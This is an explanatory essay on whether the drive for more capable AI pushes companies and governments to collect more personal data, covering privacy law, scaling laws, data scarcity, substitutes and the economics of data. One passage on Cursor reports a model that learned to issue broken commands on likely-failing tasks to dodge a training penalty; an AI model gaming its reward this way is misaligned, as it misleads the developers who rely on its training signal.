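# The Pursuit of AI Capability and the Expansion of Data Collection

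## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

Companies and governments that want more capable AI systems often seek more data about people, and some researchers argue that this is changing which kinds of data collection count as normal. In April 2026, for example, Meta began recording the keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks of its employees in the United States under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. The company wanted examples of how people use computers so that its models could learn to do office tasks, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal memos. Meta suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal leak, and had not resumed it by September, when Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026)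 appeared.

The general claim behind cases like this one is causal, and it has four links:

1. An institution wants a more capable AI system.
2. It concludes that it needs more data, or data of a different kind.
3. It changes what it collects, or gets the rule that stood in its way changed.
4. The new practice becomes normal and persists.

Capability means what an AI system can do and how well it does it, whether that is predicting which advertisement a person will click, finding one traveller in millions of records or filling in a form on a website. The institution may be an advertising company, an intelligence agency or a frontier developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that builds the most capable general-purpose models. It often looks for training data, meaning the text, images, recordings or behaviour from which a model learns. For example, a face-recognition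 system needs photographs of faces, and Meta concluded that an AI agent needs recordings of people using dropdown menus in order to use them itself.

The claim can be true even if an institution is wrong about what data it needs. Researchers use "returns to data" to mean how much a system improves with each additional unit. A spam filter trained on fifty million English emails will gain next to nothing from another thousand, but it might gain a good deal from a thousand in Welsh. If managers collect the extra English emails anyway because they believe more is better, the wish for capability has still caused the collection. Low returns matter more when asking what a society would lose by forbidding such collection.

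A series of separate decisions becomes a change of norm when the decisions persist. A collection norm is the shared or legal understanding of which data an institution may gather, from whom, for what purpose and with what permission. For example, most people accept a camera above a shop's till but not in its fitting room. A change in the norm is a ratchet if it happens easily in one direction and nobody undoes it when the original reason weakens. An example is an office block that starts photographing its visitors after a few thefts and still does so ten years after the last theft.

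### Who makes the claim

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, has made the claim most fully, at first with Caroline Meinhardt. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, a Stanford white paper, King and Meinhardt (2024) predicted that AI developers' demand for data would lead companies to collect more data, and more types of data, from consumers through means such as smart appliances and biometric cameras in public places. They expected the same demand to give companies an incentive to break two principles of privacy law, data minimisation and purpose limitation. They also described how norms weaken when people expect companies to gather their data at every turn, cannot prevent it, and come to feel that they have already lost their privacy.

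A year later, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made a narrower version of the argument, which is easier to check. It argued that developers had already scraped most of what they could from the public web, and so had a reason to turn to their own customers. The researchers read 28 documents from six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and concluded that all six appear to train their models on customers' chats by default. This is good evidence of what the companies do but weaker evidence of why they do it, because a privacy policy is a legal notice that sets out what a company may do with data and seldom explains why the policy changed. The researchers are also cautious about motive, writing only that the need for data "may lead" companies to undermine the principles.

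In an interview for Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025), King said that chatbot conversations would only become more valuable to developers and that this "flies in the face" of data minimisation. King also thought that the European Union was adjusting its rules, partly because of AI. That would be an example of an institution getting the rule changed, but an observer's impression is weak evidence of legislators' motives.

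In the same article, the privacy lawyer D. Reed Freeman Jr. agreed that a strict purpose-limitation rule would make it impossible to train a large language model. He argued that regulators should therefore pursue specific harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, and leave collection for training alone. Eduardo Ustaran, also a privacy lawyer, doubted that developers need so much data and pointed to the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose makers by his account used a lot less than their competitors. Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether the outcome is bad, since Freeman largely accepts that the pressure to collect data exists but does not object to the result.

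### Practice, written rules and expectations

People who say a norm has changed may mean that institutions do something new, that the written rules now allow it, or that the public has come to expect it. Each of these can change without the others, and treating evidence of one as evidence of another causes much confusion.

Most written rules on personal data descend from the Fair Information Practices, a US code from the early 1970s for computerised records. Its drafters assumed that the state had a legitimate need to collect data about citizens, and focused on fair treatment after collection. Legislators and regulators later applied the same approach to private companies. King and Meinhardt argue that this is how opting out of commercial data collection, rather than opting in, became the norm.

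The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, contains the best-known modern version of the two principles that King expects AI to erode. Data minimisation means that an organisation may gather and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose; in the GDPR's words, data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". King and Meinhardt give the example of online services that demand a mobile phone number at sign-up even though the service would work without one. Purpose limitation means that an organisation may not gather data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. For example, a clinic that asks for a patient's number to confirm appointments may not hand it to a firm that sells vitamins.

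Data minimisation limits what data a company collects, while purpose limitation restricts how the company can use it later. The difference matters for AI because a company can train a model on ten years of stored customer photographs without collecting anything new.

The two main forms of permission are opt-in, where an organisation may use a person's data only after they agree, and opt-out, where it may use the data until they object. King and colleagues record that Anthropic used to train its models only on the chats of users who had agreed, but in September 2025 moved to training on chats unless the user objects. Users can choose under both systems, but most people never change default settings, so the company's default determines what happens to most of the data.

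European law also lets an organisation process personal data without consent on the basis of legitimate interest, after weighing its own interests against those of the people concerned. In 2023 Meta moved its behavioural advertising in Europe onto this basis, and users had to fill in an online form to object.

Data collection can expand without a change in any of these rules. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to police forces, built its product from photographs it copied from across the internet, including from sites that prohibited copying. European law did not change to allow this, and regulators there found the company in breach. Rules can also be introduced without ending the collection they cover. The European Union has long had a law on consent for cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise and follow their visitors, but King and Meinhardt judge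 that neither that law nor the GDPR has ended collection by third parties.

Data collection also reaches people who never dealt with the collector. Economists call the effect of one person's data on another person's privacy a data externality. For example, someone who uploads a phone's address book to an app shares the numbers of friends who never agreed to it. In British law, a bulk personal dataset is one held by an intelligence service in which most of the people are of no intelligence interest, such as a passport register. Commercially available information is data about people that anyone, including governments, can buy from a broker, such as location records from phone apps.

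Expectations are harder to define. The most useful theory of them is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) requires that the collection of information suit its context and that any later sharing follow the context's norms of distribution. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that in a medical setting it is appropriate for a patient to describe a physical condition, but the patient's salary is none of the doctor's business. The doctor may then send details of the condition to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2007) also includes the roles of the people involved among the theory's key elements.

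On this view, a familiar kind of monitoring can become improper when it moves to a new setting. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* observed that Facebook and Instagram users have long had their every click recorded, and that the same was now true of people who work at the company. The data is similar in both cases, but an employee has a different relationship with Meta than a user does, and can less easily leave.

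The theory is difficult to use for studying change over time. If the standard is whatever norm people have settled into, a company that breaches a norm for long enough may end up conforming to a new one. Consent is not much help as a fixed standard either. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that people cannot understand every relevant fact when they click to agree, and called for substantive norms, specific to each context, on what websites may collect and with whom they may share it. Such norms would at least give an observer a standard for measuring how far practices have drifted.

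It is also hard to tell acceptance from resignation, because usage figures look the same whether people keep using a service out of approval or helplessness. In 2009 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, cited changing norms about sharing when the company made users' data public by default. King and Meinhardt call this disingenuous, since Facebook was itself forcing the change on its users.

### Four tests

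Causes other than the pursuit of capability could produce the same growth in collection. Data about people brings in revenue, above all through targeted advertising. Security agencies collect more when they fear an attack. Storage has become so cheap that keeping data can cost less than deciding what to delete. Companies with market power can demand data because their customers have no alternative. Where the law is permissive, a company seldom has to justify collecting data; the United States, for example, had no general federal privacy statute when King and colleagues wrote. King and Meinhardt acknowledge most of these causes. In their account, the desire to target consumers with advertisements and offers was the main driver of online surveillance over the past two decades.

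Timing is a useful first check for telling these explanations apart in a given case. An ambition that arose after the collection began cannot have caused it. By the time of the 2024 white paper, the largest technology companies had been building up stores of consumer data for at least fifteen years, so the race to build chatbots can explain why they reuse those stores but not why they built them. But a system that predicts clicks is also an AI system, and the wish to improve it may have motivated some of the original collection. Comparing dates therefore shows very little unless the system and the data are specified.

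An institution's stated reason for collecting data is also evidence, though its quality varies. Meta told its staff in a memo that its models were poor at ordinary computer use and that employees could help by doing their daily work. An internal document that states the motive this directly deserves more weight than a public notice, which is written to persuade. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", a phrase that King and colleagues think plays on users' guilt. Stated reasons can overstate or understate the pursuit of AI capability. A company may describe a revenue measure as a better service, and an agency that mainly wants a better search tool may find it easier to talk about threats.

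Comparing similar institutions under different rules does more to separate the causes, because the ambition stays roughly constant while the rules vary. King and colleagues report that developers that train on consumers' chats by default typically exclude business customers' chats, although the models and the demand for data are the same. Apple, by its own account, does not train its AI systems on user data at all. It seems that wanting capability is not enough by itself to produce the collection, and that something else, perhaps the customer's bargaining power or the way the company earns its money, determines whether it happens. Such comparisons never isolate a single cause, since business customers have contracts and trade secrets as well as bargaining power, and Apple makes much of its money from selling devices.

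The remaining test is whether collection fell when the reason for it weakened or when somebody imposed a limit. Companies have retreated in some cases. Google used to keep search records linked to a user's account indefinitely, but in 2020 it changed the default to 18 months. OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines index chats its users had shared, after a public backlash. Meta has said that participation in its keystroke programme would be optional if the programme came back.

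Meta suspended the recording because of protest and a leak, and it presumably still wants agents that can use a computer. The suspension is therefore evidence that resistance can work, but it doesn't show whether the practice would have ended by itself once the reason for it had gone. Evidence of a ratchet would have to come from cases in which the original reason weakened and the collection continued anyway. Such cases will be scarce among AI developers, since hardly any of them has stopped wanting a more capable model. The persistence part of the claim is easier to check where a threat has receded or a company has dropped the product that the data was for.

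## How much does more data improve an AI system?

Researchers have measured how much additional data improves language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. Developers track its progress by the loss, a number that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They measure its size by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

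### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls along a predictable curve, called a power law, as a developer increases the model's size, the amount of training text or the computing power. They advised developers to spend extra computing power mainly on size. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the computing power would build a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly this. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

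Two years later, DeepMind researchers reached a different conclusion after training over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so that a model twice as large gets twice as much text. It attributed the disagreement partly to method. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed training schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from the middle of longer ones, which misstated what a run planned for less text could achieve. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on over four times as much text, using the same amount of computing. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

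They also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training text. These two terms are about 0.05 and 0.22 for Gopher, and 0.09 and 0.14 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's total is lower.

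The published exponents are rounded, which matters when D is in the trillions. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the more precise exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in the original paper's source files. They also found the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and refitted the formula to data reconstructed from one of that paper's charts. The table gives the penalty for limited text under both versions.

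| Training text | Original constants (exponent 0.2849) | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants (exponent 0.3658) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 0.042 | 0.016 |

Each tenfold increase in text leaves about 52 per cent of the penalty for limited data under the original constants and 43 per cent under the newer ones, so the gains shrink faster with the newer constants. Under the original constants, a model of Chinchilla's size would give the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of 14.4 per cent after training on one trillion tokens, 15.6 per cent after ten trillion and 16.2 per cent after a hundred trillion. A perfect predictor would average 18.4 per cent.

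Small differences in loss like these can matter a good deal. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.05 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 per cent better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Going from ten trillion to a hundred trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.04. The comparison is rough, since a hundred trillion tokens is 200 times as much text as any of the models used to fit the formula was trained on.

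The Chinchilla paper's recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than its constants, and Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply the same ratio. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differed from its own descriptions of the models by up to 15.2 per cent, but the ratio stayed close to 20 whichever count they used.

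Under this ratio, developers need more text as their computing power grows. The computation needed for training rises with model size multiplied by the amount of text, so a company that buys a hundred times the computing power needs ten times the text to use it well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers use far more text than the ratio calls for, because a small model trained for much longer is cheaper to run afterwards than a larger one. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B has about 8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 for each parameter.

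### The stock of public text

If developers keep needing more text, they may run out of it. In 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They warned that the forecast assumed no major improvement in how efficiently developers use data, an assumption they thought unrealistic.

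Their caution was sensible, since the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A June 2024 PBS news report, *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*, attributed the change partly to new techniques for getting more out of existing data, including training on the same sources several times.

The revised estimate multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. The result is about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is junk, and the researchers think a developer can use only 10 to 40 per cent of it without harming the model. Repetition makes up for some of the loss, since a model still learns something from a text the second and third time. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion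 tokens and using each one three times gives about 300 trillion, which is also the central estimate in *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper.

The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Figures published since then are still well short of 300 trillion. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 8B was trained on more than that. The forecast may still prove right, because several of the largest developers do not disclose how much text they use. Either way, researchers are preparing for a shortage. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) both deal with training when text is limited.

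Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private text to the indexed web would postpone the shortage of training data by only about a year and a half. Social platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion) by their estimate, and messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about the same, but datasets that grow 2.4 times a year would soon use up even a stock several times larger. The researchers also expect private text to be of lower quality than web pages, call its use a grave violation of users' privacy, and note that it is divided among rival companies. Getting more text is therefore a weak reason for a developer to want people's messages. A good technical reason would have to be that the messages contain something public text lacks.

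### The kind of data

The scaling formula treats every token as coming from the same mixture, so it doesn't help a developer decide what to collect next. An experiment in *The Common Pile v0.1* is a better guide. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, so that only the source of the text varied. One dataset was their own Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text with many research papers, patents and court decisions. Another was FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages.

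The model trained on the Common Pile did best on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science, while the model trained on FineWeb did best on most of the other tests. The Common Pile model was significantly worse at everyday common sense, for example on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for an ordinary scene. Kandpal and colleagues cite other research showing that HellaSwag scores depend most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, and their corpus contains little of it. Adding a few billion more tokens of patents would presumably not have fixed this weakness.

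Data can also come from people doing the task that a developer wants the system to do. Cursor makes a code editor with a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they used these reactions to train Tab through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

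In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing it raises the expected score only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward is more complicated, but the principle is the same. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

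This method needs a continuous supply of data because its calculation is valid only for reactions to the version of the model being trained. Reactions to older versions are much less useful, so after each update Cursor has to send the new version to its users and watch what they do with it. In 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, with smaller gains. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a comparison on live users, 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor normally trains Composer in simulated programming environments, which it says has worked very well, but it wanted to use live users because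 a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

User reactions can also mislead. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. GitHub, which makes a rival coding assistant, tuned its original model to maximise acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it now also optimises for how much of the suggested code users keep. Neither company reports training the same model on paid testers' judgements instead, so their results show that users' reactions are useful but not that they are necessary.

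Teaching a model to operate a computer is a more disputed case. Some evidence supports Meta's view that its models needed recordings of people at work. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that agents succeed more often when trained on more recorded computer use, although the size of the gain varies by benchmark.

But the examples need not come from a company's own staff. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) converted 39,000 tutorial videos into about 1.5 million individual steps, such as clicks and keystrokes, and an agent trained on these steps as well as human demonstrations did better than one trained without the steps. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how Standard Intelligence, a small AI company, trained its model on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings, using a second model to label what the user was doing. The company later wrote in *A Brief Fundraising Update*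 that this work had turned computer use from a problem limited by data into one limited by computing power. Meta seems to have been right that such models learn from watching people, but it is less clear that it had to watch its own employees.

### Substitutes and their costs

Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models produce, is the most plentiful substitute. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But when models are trained on the output of earlier models over several rounds, their text can become less and less varied, a problem called model collapse. Mixing human text back in reduces it. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on AI and the creative economy, describes the evidence as mixed on whether recent models have suffered from model collapse, and predicts that verifiably human work will become much more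 valuable over the next five years. If so, synthetic data could increase the demand for human text.

Synthetic data works much better where a machine can check it, for example by verifying a proof or running a program's tests. A developer can then let a model make thousands of attempts and reinforce the ones that succeed. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself, and its AlphaGeometry trained only on synthetic geometry data, so neither needed information about people. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had shown the most promise in mathematics, programming and games, and that it was unclear whether this would carry over to ordinary language, where checking is harder.

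Computer use has since moved partly into the checkable group. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training an agent across many simulated software environments, with small programs that test whether each task ended in the right state. After each round, the developers adjust the training mixture based on the kinds of task the model still fails at. This takes a great deal of computing power, and people must build the environments and write the tests. The method also works only for tasks with a definite end state, so a program can check that an agent booked the right flight but not whether the traveller found its questions annoying.

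Openly licensed text replaces some of what developers now copy from the web without permission. Kandpal and colleagues followed their controlled test with two models of 7 billion parameters, called Comma, trained on one and two trillion tokens from the Common Pile. The one-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget, such as the first version of Meta's Llama, on over half of the tests. It was especially strong at programming but again weak at everyday common sense. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2, although its training repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, with at least 18 times the training budget, did better on most tests. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that TinyComma, a smaller successor also trained only on the Common Pile, was the best open model of its size on a set of standard language tests.

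The Common Pile protects privacy less than it appears to. A licence settles copyright, but the people a document describes have usually not granted one. The corpus contains US court decisions, comments on GitHub, and every discussion on the Ubuntu project's public chat channels since 2004. Its compilers replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but this does little to protect someone named in a lawsuit.

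Differential privacy deals with that problem more directly. It is a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would be almost the same if any single item were missing from its training data. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy throughout. Each training step limits how far any one passage can change the model, then adds random noise to hide what remains. VaultGemma's guarantee is that blanking out any one passage of 1,024 tokens would change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a minute chance of failure.

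Google's researchers then tested the model for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model without the guarantee had memorised some text.

Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma less capable. It performs about as well as ordinary models did roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11, against 40 for Gemma 3 of the same size. The gap was much smaller on a test of social common sense, where it scored 46 against 49. This pattern makes sense because differential privacy limits the influence of individual training examples. A fact that appears in just a few documents depends on that influence, whereas thousands of documents teach the same general lessons about how people behave. *The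 Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) treats the loss as a trade-off between privacy and hallucination, a model's tendency to make up facts.

The guarantee also doesn't fully protect someone whose address appears in many places, because it treats repeated passages as separate items. Although differential privacy limits what leaks out of a model, it doesn't limit what the developer collects. Google still gathered and used 13 trillion tokens, the same data it used for an ordinary model in the same family.

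### Where personal data is hard to replace

AI systems can most easily do without personal data in mathematics, programming and other work whose results can be checked. To become fluent in a language, they need a great deal of human writing, but almost none of it has to come from private messages. To learn everyday common sense, they seem to need the kind of writing people post on personal blogs and hobby pages. This writing is personal but public, and developers could ask its authors for permission to use it.

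Data from real people is harder to replace when the system has to predict how people will react, for example in deciding when to interrupt a programmer, whether an answer has satisfied the person who asked, or which explanation a beginner will follow. Simulated users introduce their own errors, as Cursor's researchers point out, and the real reactions have to be recent. Developers can still get some of this data by paying people. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying for enough new writing to matter for general training would take ten million people typing eight hours a day and cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Data for a single task is a much smaller purchase. The human demonstrations behind VideoAgentTrek totaled about 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a large training set.

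When a system must know something about a particular person, there is no substitute for data about that person. A face-recognition program could learn to compare faces from photographs of paid volunteers, but it can name a stranger only if that stranger's photograph is on file. Likewise, an advertising system that chooses what to show a user based on their browsing needs that user's browsing data, and an intelligence agency can find a passenger in travel records only if the records include that passenger. These systems use personal data when they run as well as in training, so a better training method doesn't reduce the need for it. The pressure to collect data from everyone is therefore strongest in advertising and intelligence. Frontier developers mostly have alternatives, though a company that already has its users' reactions on its own servers has little reason to pay for them.

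## Why do organisations collect more data than people would choose to give?

A company that expects only a small gain from more data may still collect a great deal of it, because the data costs so little. Most people hand over their data in exchange for a free service, and a small reward is often enough to get more. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) cites a survey in which most of the MIT students surveyed were willing to share the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. The friends were offered nothing for their addresses, so the survey is weak support for the conclusion some economists draw from such behaviour, that people place little value on privacy.

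### How Bob's data lowers the price of Ann's

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) attributes the low price of data to the data externality, the effect of one person's data on another's privacy. Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours with similar jobs and tastes. Each would lose 10 euros' worth of privacy if a company learned all about them, and the company would gain 6 euros per person. If neither person's data revealed anything about the other, the company would have to pay each of them 10 euros to gain 6, so it would buy nothing. This is the right outcome because the privacy loss exceeds the company's gain.

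Now suppose the company can work out 80 per cent of what it wants to know about Ann from Bob's data, and the other way round. Once Bob has shared, Ann loses 8 even if she refuses, so she sells her data for the remaining 2. Bob expects Ann to share, reasons in the same way and also sells for 2.

| | Ann | Bob | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy lost | −10 | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| Payment | +2 | +2 | −4 | 0 |
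| Value of the data | 0 | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| Result | −8 | −8 | +8 | −8 |

Ann and Bob both agreed to the sale, and neither would have gained by refusing alone. But if both had refused, the first to give in would have lost 10 for a payment of 2, so both would have kept refusing. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when more than one outcome is possible, the company can steer people to the one it prefers. This is a strong assumption for two neighbours who can talk to each other, but a fairly reasonable one for millions of strangers. The company also doesn't need to steer people if some of them don't mind sharing. If Bob valued his privacy at only 1, he would sell whatever Ann did, and Ann would lose 8 even if she turned down every offer.

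In the full model, the company wants to estimate a number for each person, such as how much they would pay for a holiday. A person's data is that number plus some random noise. The correlation ρ measures how closely two people's numbers are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When the company's estimate of someone improves, it gains 1 for each unit of improvement and the person loses v, their value of privacy. For two people with the same v, and numbers with a variance of one, the company has to pay each of them

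p = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

The price is v/2 when the two people's numbers are unrelated and v/6 when they are identical. Each person's loss rises from v/2 to 2v/3 over the same range, because when the numbers are identical the company has two noisy readings of the same number. The table shows how much of the loss the payment covers, and how highly people can value their privacy before the company stops buying.

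| Correlation | Share of the loss that the payment covers | Highest v at which the company still buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 25% | 4.0 |

When v is above 1, people lose more from any purchase than the company gains. This net loss disappears if the data is worth little to the company. If it valued full knowledge of Ann and Bob at less than 2 euros each, it wouldn't pay even the reduced price. The net loss also disappears if people care less about their privacy. If Ann and Bob each valued theirs at 5, the sale would produce a net gain, although the company would still pay them much less than they lost.

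Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a single company's data market is efficient if the people who value their privacy more than the company values their information have data unrelated to anyone else's. Even a weak correlation with other people's data can make the market inefficient. In one of their examples, ten people value their privacy at nine-tenths of what the information is worth to the company, and ten others value theirs at more than the information is worth. If the second group values privacy at five times what the information is worth, their formula implies that a correlation of about 0.08 between the groups is enough for the market to do more harm than good.

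Competition between platforms doesn't reliably help. Some users may move to a smaller platform because other users of the large one reveal too much about them, and everyone then loses some of the benefit of being on the same network. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that would remove from the shared data anything that reveals information about people who chose not to sell. This would protect Ann from Bob's decision, but the intermediary would have to hold the data of both.

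### When other people's data helps

One person's data can also benefit others. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) note in *The Economics of Social Data* that Google's search results depend on what earlier users chose, and that the traffic app Waze combines data from its whole network of drivers. In their model, a data company buys information from consumers and sells it to a producer who sets prices. It can also share the information with the consumers, who learn more about their own tastes. The company pays each person only for what their own data adds. That contribution shrinks as more people take part, so each payment falls, and sometimes the total does too.

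Collecting data is most profitable when many people have similar tastes, because each person's data then adds little to everyone else's and costs the company little. Consumers benefit most when they learn something about themselves from other people's data, as when a recommendation turns up a book they would not have found. If they already know what they want, the company still profits, but the data mainly helps the producer decide how much to charge them. A market can produce too little sharing as well as too much, because some sharing would help consumers but earn the company nothing.

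Bergemann and colleagues also find that the company has a reason to remove identities before selling the data whenever identified data would reduce the total gains from trade. A company that gets data cheaply therefore doesn't always use it in the most intrusive way. This result depends on consumers who look alike before their data is collected and on a single company that pays them in cash, whereas most real platforms pay with a service.

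Data collection can also benefit or harm people who never dealt with the collector. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a supermarket that analyses the purchases of loyalty-card members who agreed to it. The shop can then predict with reasonable accuracy that a woman who buys certain products is pregnant, even if she never joined the scheme.

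*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) shows that disclosing one person's data can help or harm others whose data is correlated with it. Suppose that an insurer can charge Ann either 1 or 3. It earns more by charging 3 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she would pay that much. If a retailer's data on Bob raises the insurer's estimate of that chance from 30 to 40 per cent, Ann's price triples. If the data lowers the estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, her price drops to 1. The retailer has no reason to take either effect into account. In Sun's model, the effect disappears under perfect competition because sellers cannot adjust their prices to what they believe about a customer.

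All these results depend on how well one person's data predicts another's. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, warn against assuming that AI can infer "everything from everything". They argue that developers often force a complicated trait to fit data that has little to do with it. Employability, for example, is hard to define, let alone infer from a recorded interview. If they are right, the 80 per cent in the example of Ann and Bob is far too high for many traits. But Ann will still sell her data cheaply if she believes, even wrongly, that the company already knows most of it. Exaggerated claims about AI may therefore lower the price of data even where the inferences are poor.

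### Data that can be used again

The best argument for using data widely is that it is non-rival, meaning that any number of companies can train a model on the same photographs without using them up. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. A version trained only on one hospital's patients learns from a small sample. If every developer could use the images from every hospital, doctors everywhere would have better software without anyone having to photograph more patients.

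In their numerical example, doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4 per cent. The gain from sharing data is still large, because a firm that can learn from thousands of others has far more data than it could collect alone. The table compares four arrangements. Welfare is the percentage of their consumption under the ideal arrangement that people would need to be as well off as they are under the arrangement being measured, including the harm from lost privacy.

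| Arrangement | Share of its own customers' data that a firm uses | Share of the data that other firms use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| Law forbids selling data | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

Firms that own data use all of it themselves, which is more than their customers would choose. They also sell little of it, because a rival could use it to replace them. A ban on sales scores low mainly because each firm can then learn only from its own customers.

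Jones and Tonetti present these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates for the US economy. They assume that having all of one's data shared with every firm is as bad as a 10 per cent cut in consumption, that every firm's data is equally useful to others, and that firms don't use data to charge people different prices. *Is data nonrivalrous*, a response from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, objects that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Sharing one firm's data with another gains nothing if the second firm has no use for it.

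Their case for consumer ownership also leaves out the data externality, which arises because one person's data can reveal information about others. Ann can own her data and price it carefully, but she cannot stop Bob from selling data that reveals something about her. If their model included this externality, the ideal level of sharing would probably be lower, though the argument for reusing medical images would still be strong.

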